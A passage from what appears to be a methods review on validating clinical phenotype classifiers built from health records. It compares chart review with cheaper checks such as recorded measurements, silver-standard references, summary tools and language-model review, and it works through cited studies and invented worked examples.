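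Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. For a rare disease, even a low error rate can make recall look much lower than it is. In the example where a classifier finds 150 cases and misses 50, its true recall is 75%. If reviewers wrongly saw the disease in 1% of healthy patients, they would add about 98 false cases to the 50 missed ones, and recall would appear to be 50%. It is therefore worth having a specialist recheck every apparent case among the patients the classifier did not mark.

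### What a review costs

In the review that Lotspeich and colleagues describe, four trained reviewers spent a total of 100 hours over six months checking 11,472 laboratory results and vital signs for 100 patients. Ostropolets's clinicians only had to decide whether each patient had one condition, and they took 67 minutes on average to review 20 charts. At these rates, two reviewers who each read all 150 charts in the obesity design would need between 17 and 300 hours in total. The total should be near the low end, because identifying obesity mostly requires finding a height and a weight.

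Chart review takes more work as the number of concepts and hospitals grows. Zhou and colleagues trained 21 classifiers, and reviewing 150 charts for each would take two reviewers about 350 hours, even at the faster rate. More hospitals add to the work because precision can differ between them. The broadest version of Wang's algorithm had a precision of 72% at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and 58% at Mass General Brigham in Boston, although the two sites had different reviewers as well as different patients.

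Some teams can't get access to the charts. The British platform whose clinicians reviewed charts for bleeding had published 51 algorithms but could test only the one for bleeding this way.

Checking a classifier also takes far more expert time than setting it up. One reviewer would need more than eight hours to read 150 charts at the faster rate, while the physician in the emergency department study spent ten minutes choosing anchors for each concept.

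## Checks that need fewer expert labels

A team that has trained 21 classifiers will rarely find enough experts to read 150 charts for each one. Some checks need less expert time because they use data the hospital already holds or gain more information from each hour an expert spends. Each check tests only part of what a classifier's name implies.

| Check | What it requires | Claims it tests |
|---|---|---|
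| Recorded measurements | Values such as height and weight | Right patients, correct probabilities |
| Feature feedback | A clinician's opinion of the covariates | Right evidence |
| Removal test | Retraining the classifier | Right evidence |
| Silver-standard evaluation | A second model as the reference | Right patients |
| Faster chart review | Fewer hours of reading | Right patients, correct probabilities |
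| Language-model review | A language model and a small expert sample | Right patients, correct probabilities |

The fourth claim, that the classifier also works in other hospitals and years, requires a team to repeat the checks there.

### Recorded measurements

For obesity, a researcher can count how many of the classifier's marked patients with a recorded body mass index (BMI) have a value of 30 or above. BMI has to be left out of the covariates, or the classifier could predict obesity from the same measurement used to check it. The recorded BMIs can also test the classifier's probabilities, since about 60% of patients with a predicted probability near 0.6 should be obese.

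The weak point is that not every patient is weighed. Lotspeich and colleagues note that measurements in health records depend on clinical decisions, so the missing values probably differ from the recorded ones. Suppose the 2,157 new positives for obesity divide as follows (the breakdown is invented).

| New positives | Patients | With a recorded BMI | BMI of 30 or more | Share obese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
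| Visit the clinic often | 1,157 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Visit rarely | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 2,157 | 1,200 | 900 | 75% |

The figure of 75% is too high because frequent visitors supply most of the measurements. If we apply each group's share to all its patients, precision among the new positives is 66%. This correction assumes that, within each group, patients with and without a measurement are alike. Without that assumption, precision could be anywhere from 42% to 86%.

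Recorded values also contain errors. Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, describe 62,129 patients with an obesity code whose average BMI was 36.3, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25.8, which is wider than real adults vary. One value in 800 that is too high by 700 could produce this spread, and a mistyped height can cause an error of that size. A researcher should remove impossible values first.

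For some conditions, a measurement can confirm that a patient has the condition but cannot rule it out. A long-term blood sugar value (hemoglobin A1c) of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes, but a patient whose treatment works may be below that level. If a researcher counted such patients as healthy, a classifier that correctly labeled them as diabetic would appear to be wrong.

### Asking clinicians about covariates

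A clinician can read a classifier's weights in a few minutes. An implausible covariate with a large weight is a warning, but a plausible list is only weak reassurance. Two covariates that usually occur together can split their weight in almost any proportion, so a sleep apnea diagnosis and a nighttime breathing machine may each look unimportant. A weight also doesn't show how many patients have the covariate, and even a very large weight matters little if only five do.

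In feature feedback, the clinician's opinion changes the classifier. Lage and Doshi-Velez ask the user to decide which covariates belong to a concept instead of which patients have it. The user starts each concept with one covariate, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. The program ranks the other covariates by how much each would improve the prediction of the outcome and keeps the top 5%. From these it proposes the one the user is most likely to accept, given earlier answers about similar covariates. A patient has the concept if the record contains at least one accepted covariate.

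They tested this by predicting whether patients with depression at a Boston-area hospital would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant, and whether restaurant reviews came with a good or bad rating. The program made ten proposals per concept, and the other concept-based methods got the same number of answers from the user. Guessing would be right half the time.

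| Method | Concept accuracy, patients | Outcome accuracy, patients | Concept accuracy, restaurants | Outcome accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature feedback | 77.8% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Labeling patients or restaurants | 59.8% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 75.3% |
| Topic model guided by chosen features | 64.8% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 81.1% |
| Random forest without concepts | – | 67.0% | – | 93.5% |

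Feature feedback produced by far the most accurate concepts. The topic model's concepts were worse, and one mixed "creamy" and "texture" with "vegas", but it predicted restaurant ratings better than feature feedback did. The random forest, a standard model that uses no named concepts, predicted ratings best.

No clinician took part in the experiment. Lage and Doshi-Velez listed the relevant features for each concept, with a psychiatrist's advice on the clinical ones, and a simulated user accepted every proposed feature that was on the list. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a list efficiently, but not that the list identifies the patients who have anxiety. The researchers warn that a real user might accept a feature that makes the concept worse.

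Lotspeich's team did ask clinicians the question, although for a different purpose. They wanted diagnosis codes that could stand in for missing measurements, and a language model proposed search terms that matched 275 codes in their patients' records. Two clinicians reviewed the codes, and 243 were accepted by at least one of them. The clinicians rejected diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance that shares little with ordinary diabetes except the name. That code had come from the clinicians' own original search terms, so the matches were worth checking even when experts had written the terms. A program that used the approved codes filled in as many missing values as the human chart reviewers had.

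A clinician could review the 139 covariates of the COVID-19 study in an hour or two. If the clinician rejected sleep apnea and every other disease that accompanies obesity, the remaining covariates might identify very few of the known positives. The team would then know, before anyone reads a chart, that its data can't support a faithful obesity classifier. But feature feedback cannot correct selective coding, because a covariate that belongs to the concept may still get too much weight.

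### Removing a suspected proxy

In a removal test, the researcher deletes a suspected proxy, such as sleep apnea, from the covariates, retrains the classifier and lists the patients whose classification changes. A quicker version keeps the trained model and sets the covariate to "absent" for everyone. This shows which classifications depend on sleep apnea in the current model, while retraining shows whether the rest of the record can replace it.

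A patient who loses the mark may still be obese, since many people with sleep apnea are. The test shows what the mark depended on and gives the researcher a short list of patients whose BMI or chart is worth checking.

The result can be falsely reassuring if other covariates carry the same information. If the researcher removes only sleep apnea, the classifier can rely on records of the sleep study or the breathing machine and still flag nearly all the same patients. The researcher should therefore remove all the related covariates together.

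The estimate of δ can also distort the result. In the earlier example with 1,000 invented patients, sleep apnea was the only covariate and the true δ was 0.155. Without sleep apnea, every patient has a raw score of 0.051. Dividing by the true δ gives a probability of 0.33, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier marks nobody. The usual estimate of δ gives every patient a probability of 1 when the covariates are uninformative, so the classifier marks all 1,000. The effect is smaller with real data, but removing a useful covariate could still raise the number of patients marked. Comparing the same number of top-scoring patients before and after removal avoids this problem.

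Researchers can also describe, as a group, the patients a classifier marks, and compare the descriptions across databases without labeling anyone. *CohortDiagnostics* is a tool for doing this. It could show, for example, that one hospital's "obese" patients are twenty years older than another's. However, the marked patients' similarity to known positives is poor evidence that the classifier represents the concept, because it picks patients for that similarity.

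### A second model as the reference

When no measurement defines the concept, a team can use silver-standard labels, which come from a rule or a model and take little effort to produce but are imperfect. *PheValuator* (Swerdel, Hripcsak and Ryan, 2019) builds a reference from such labels to test rules that identify diseases from codes.

For heart attacks, the team's positive examples were patients with at least five recorded heart attack diagnoses, two or more of them from hospital stays. The negative examples were random patients without any of the diagnosis codes. The team mixed the two groups to match the disease's estimated prevalence, so for a prevalence of 10% they would use 1,500 positives and 13,500 negatives. They trained a logistic regression on the rest of the record and applied it to about two million random patients in the largest databases. They then used each patient's predicted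 probability of the disease in place of a reviewer's yes or no.

*Performance evaluation of case definitions of type 1 diabetes* explains the calculation with four patients. A rule marks patients A and C, whose reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and leaves out B and D, with 0.3 and 0.1. The expected number of correct marks is 1.5 out of 2, so precision is 75%. The expected number of cases among all four is 1.9, so recall is 1.5 / 1.9, or 79%. Most chart reviews don't estimate recall, but this method does.

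The first version of PheValuator left the disease's own codes out of the model so that they would not be used to evaluate themselves. Its estimates were too low. It estimated the precision of one heart attack rule at 47% to 71%, depending on the database, while an earlier chart review had found 86%. *PheValuator 2.0* (Swerdel, Schuemie and Ryan, 2021) restored the codes, and the estimates rose to between 85% and 92%. The new version also divided the record into time windows, so the codes may not explain the whole improvement.

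*PheValuator 2.0* (Swerdel, Schuemie and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger comparison of the method with published validation studies, covering 90 rules for 19 conditions. The differences were less than 5% for precision and for specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom a rule correctly leaves out. The precision result is impressive, but agreement on specificity is easier to achieve because almost any rule for a rare disease leaves out nearly everyone. The paper does not claim similar agreement for recall, which chart reviews measure less often.

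These results don't transfer to a classifier learned from an anchor, because the reference model learns in much the same way and can adopt the same proxies. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients, 100 have sleep apnea and 330 are obese. A classifier marks the 100 who have sleep apnea, and a reference model gives them a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1.

| | According to the reference | In truth |
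|---|---|---|
| Obese patients | 180 | 330 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 50% | 18% |

The classifier scores well against the reference because both rely on sleep apnea. This kind of reference could also give a good classifier a low score. PheValuator estimates prevalence from the share of patients with at least one code. In the COVID-19 study, only 433 of about 9,375 test patients had the obesity anchor, so a reference built this way would put the number of obese patients at roughly 430. The classifier marked 2,421 patients as obese, so its estimated precision could hardly exceed 18%, compared with about 79% at Pennsylvania's actual obesity rate. A silver standard for obesity would need a prevalence figure from an outside source and, if possible, evidence that the classifier didn't use.

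### Making chart review faster

Ostropolets and colleagues designed KEEPER (Knowledge-Enhanced Electronic Profile Review), a program that replaces the chart with a one-page summary of coded data. It arranges the data in the order of a diagnosis: symptoms, history, tests, competing diagnoses, treatment and complications. In one example, a 70-year-old man had a code for acute appendicitis but was vomiting blood. Doctors examined his stomach with a camera, ordered no abdominal scan and gave him drugs that reduce stomach acid. A reader can quickly see that appendicitis was probably only a suspicion.

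The four clinicians who read 20 charts per condition also judged the same patients from these summaries, at least a week apart.

| | Charts | KEEPER summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 20 patients | 67 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Patients on whom both clinicians agreed | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Judgments that matched the final reference | 86.9% | 88.1% |

The summaries cut review time by more than half with no loss of accuracy, although someone first has to choose the relevant codes for each condition. The clinicians also agreed more often when they used summaries, but this gain is partly misleading. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, they agreed on all 20 patients, yet only 80% of their judgments were right, compared with 85% when they read charts. The summaries lacked some early notes about asthma, and two people who read the same incomplete page can easily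 make the same mistake. The study also included only patients an algorithm had flagged, so it can't show whether summaries help find missed cases. For obesity, a summary that lists sleep apnea but no weight would lead the reviewer to make the same guess as the classifier.

Another approach keeps the notes but highlights the relevant words. Wang, Hahn and colleagues used it to test codes for intentional self-harm among patients with obesity codes. On 40 charts, the median review time fell from 11.4 to 6.0 minutes. They give the reduction as 48% in their discussion but 40% in their abstract. They warn that highlighting can draw attention away from the rest of the text.

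The team also used the results to decide when to stop reviewing. The reviewers read charts in batches of ten, half with a self-harm code and half without one but with a related term in the notes. After each batch, the team calculated a 95% interval for precision, planning to stop once the whole interval lay above or below 75%. That happened after 120 charts, but the reviewers read all 530 to see what would have been lost by stopping there.

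| | After 120 charts | After 530 charts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (95% interval) | 60% (47% to 72%) | 63% (58% to 69%) |
| Recall (95% interval) | 93% (21% to 94%) | 82% (49% to 92%) |

Stopping early would have avoided 77% of the chart reading and hardly changed the estimate of precision, but the estimate of recall was very unreliable. The later charts contained one missed case. Because the 265 charts without a code represented 14,260 patients, that case counted as 54 cases and lowered estimated recall by 11 points. The team read no charts for another 47,308 patients, who had neither a code nor a related term, and assumed that none of them had harmed themselves.

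### Where to spend the labels

A team with a fixed number of labels must also decide which patients to label. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) examines a design that picks 200 of 1,028 visits by predicted probability: 80 from the top tenth, 80 from the bottom tenth and 40 from the middle. If the middle means everything in between, each of those 40 charts represents about 21 visits, while each of the other charts represents about 1.3. Estimates for patients near the threshold will therefore be rough.

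*RELEAP* chooses the patients whose labels most improve a later prediction. The study corrected smoking labels to predict lung cancer among 238,119 patients in Duke University's health system. Only 9% had a smoking code, although about 30% had reported that they smoked or used to. With the chosen labels corrected, the AUC for lung cancer rose from 0.774 to 0.807, the same as with every label corrected. A much simpler method, which chooses the patients whose predictions are least certain, also reached 0.807.

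This result is little evidence that RELEAP would save experts' time, because its 82,000 labels came from patients' own reports and a language model that read the notes. At the pace of Ostropolets's clinicians, that many chart reviews would take about 4,600 hours. The way RELEAP chooses patients is also a concern when the aim is to represent a concept faithfully. Choosing them to improve predictions may leave in place a mistake that helps prediction, such as an "obesity" mark on a thin patient who is at high risk for another reason.

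Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, used expert labels only to evaluate their models of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. They trained the models on four silver-standard labels, including the number of diagnosis codes and the number of words in the notes that begin with "anaph". They tested the models on 145 reviewed episodes at Kaiser Permanente Washington and 254 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

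| Silver-standard label | AUC at Kaiser | AUC at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.68–0.75 | 0.66 |
| Three labels based on notes | 0.87–0.93 | 0.51–0.60 |

The ranges include models from both sites, and where a model was trained made little difference, but the sites' notes differed. Kaiser's came from outpatient visits and messages, often written after the emergency, and patients who mentioned anaphylaxis in them had usually had it. Vanderbilt's included notes from long hospital stays in which the reaction was a minor matter. A team that reviewed charts only at Kaiser would have chosen a text-based model that was little better than guessing at Vanderbilt.

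A reader looking only at the other measures could have missed this failure. At Vanderbilt, the text-based models had a recall of 96% to 98% and a precision of 72% to 74% at the chosen thresholds. They reached those figures by marking around nine in ten episodes as anaphylaxis, when about 69% of the reviewed episodes were real cases.

### Language models as chart reviewers

A language model can read thousands of records in the time a person needs for a few dozen. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (2025), Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues gave KEEPER summaries to GPT-4 and three other models that are now well out of date. An algorithm had selected the patients, mostly by a diagnosis code, and the model had to determine whether each one had the disease. The table shows how GPT-4's answers changed as the researchers added instructions.

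| Instructions | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Also discuss the evidence for and against | 98.0% | 7.3% |
| Also write a clinical narrative | 97.5% | 19.4% |
| Also remember that a diagnosis alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Also follow guidance on uncertainty | 86.8% | 83.9% |
| Also consider two examples | 82.8% | 73.4% |

With the plain question, GPT-4 treated the diagnosis code as proof and confirmed the diagnosis for nearly every patient. Checked this way, almost any code-based classifier would have looked precise. Adding one sentence to the instructions changed the result greatly, so a team has to test the exact instructions it will use, and retest them when it changes models. In the final tests on ten diseases, GPT-4 performed roughly as well as human reviewers, with recall from 78% to 98% and specificity from 48% to 98%.

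GPT-4 reviewed 25,000 possible cases of rheumatoid arthritis in 92 hours for about $900. Human review would have cost $2.5 million at a typical price of $100 per chart. GPT-4 accepted 360 patients as having the disease. Measured against GPT-4's labels, an existing algorithm had a precision of 56.5%, with an interval of 52% to 61%. That interval accounts for chance variation but not for GPT-4's mistakes. Because the disease was so rare among the cases reviewed, half of the 360 patients could be wrongly included even if GPT-4 correctly rejected 99.3% of the patients without it.

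High accuracy can mislead when most of the signs being checked are absent. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model looked for several hundred signs and symptoms in 303 admission notes and agreed with a physician on 99.3% of the answers. Most signs were absent from most notes, so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored about 99%. The model found 69.7% of the signs that the physician had recorded, and 68.4% of the signs it reported were correct. Its kappa with the physician was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two physicians. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects how hard the notes are to interpret.

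The human answers can also be wrong. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a model's entries from cancer patients' notes matched the routine human entries 83.8% of the time. When reviewers checked the human entries, about 7.5% did not match the notes. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, and they can be more common. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, where a model recommended breathing support, physicians found important information missing in 6 of 20 cases and incorrect content in 3.

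### Correcting many machine labels with a few expert ones

A team doesn't need a perfect language model if it knows how the model errs. It can have the model label every patient, have experts label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and use the differences as a correction:

corrected share = model's share among all patients + (experts' share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose two models review all 2,157 new positives for obesity, and experts read 200 of the charts. The results are invented.

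| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model calls obese | 1,800 (83.4%) | 1,661 (77.0%) |
| Sampled charts where only the model says obese | 25 | 6 |
| Sampled charts where only the experts say obese | 8 | 2 |
| Corrected share | 75% | 75% |
| 95% margin of error | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |

The weaker model labels 17 too many patients as obese in the sample of 200, or 8.5 points, and subtracting those points from 83.4% gives 75%. Both models lead to the right answer, but the stronger one saves more expert work. The 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of 5.7 points, which the weaker model barely narrows. With the stronger model, the margin is as narrow as if experts had read about 700 charts.

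The correction applies only to the group from which the sample came. A language model that infers obesity from sleep apnea would produce most of its false positives among patients with sleep apnea, and the overall average would not show this. To test whether the *classifier* relies on sleep apnea, the team needs experts to label one sample of patients with sleep apnea and another of patients without it. The team can also reduce these false positives by telling the model to answer "obese" only if it can quote a weight and height. *ssROC* (2023) provides software for the related task of evaluating classifiers with both labeled and unlabeled patients.

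### What still needs an expert

Someone has to define a clinical concept before a program can apply it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (2026) tested two leading models on turning written definitions of five conditions into database queries. The main obstacle was the quality of the documentation, not the models' ability, and the study concludes that experts still need to supervise. Even a stronger model can't determine from health records whether "immunocompromised" should include people without a spleen.

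Some cases also require a judgment about what the patient intended. In the self-harm study, 98 patients with a code didn't meet the definition. For 28 of them, the notes contained only a routine statement that the patient had no suicidal or homicidal thoughts, which a program could learn to dismiss. Another 16 had taken an overdose but denied that they meant to hurt themselves, and their clinical teams agreed. The reviewers relied on the teams' assessments and took unclear cases to a psychiatrist. The guide Rethinking Clinical Trials says that for mental and behavioral conditions, the best source is often the patient or an expert clinician's observation, and that for many complex diseases nobody knows which source is best.

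Experts must also decide whether a covariate is evidence of the concept or a proxy for it, and label the sample used to correct a language model's output. But an expert can't tell from the record whether a patient is obese if the patient was never weighed. To learn how many obese patients the classifier misses in this group, a clinic would have to weigh a random sample of them.
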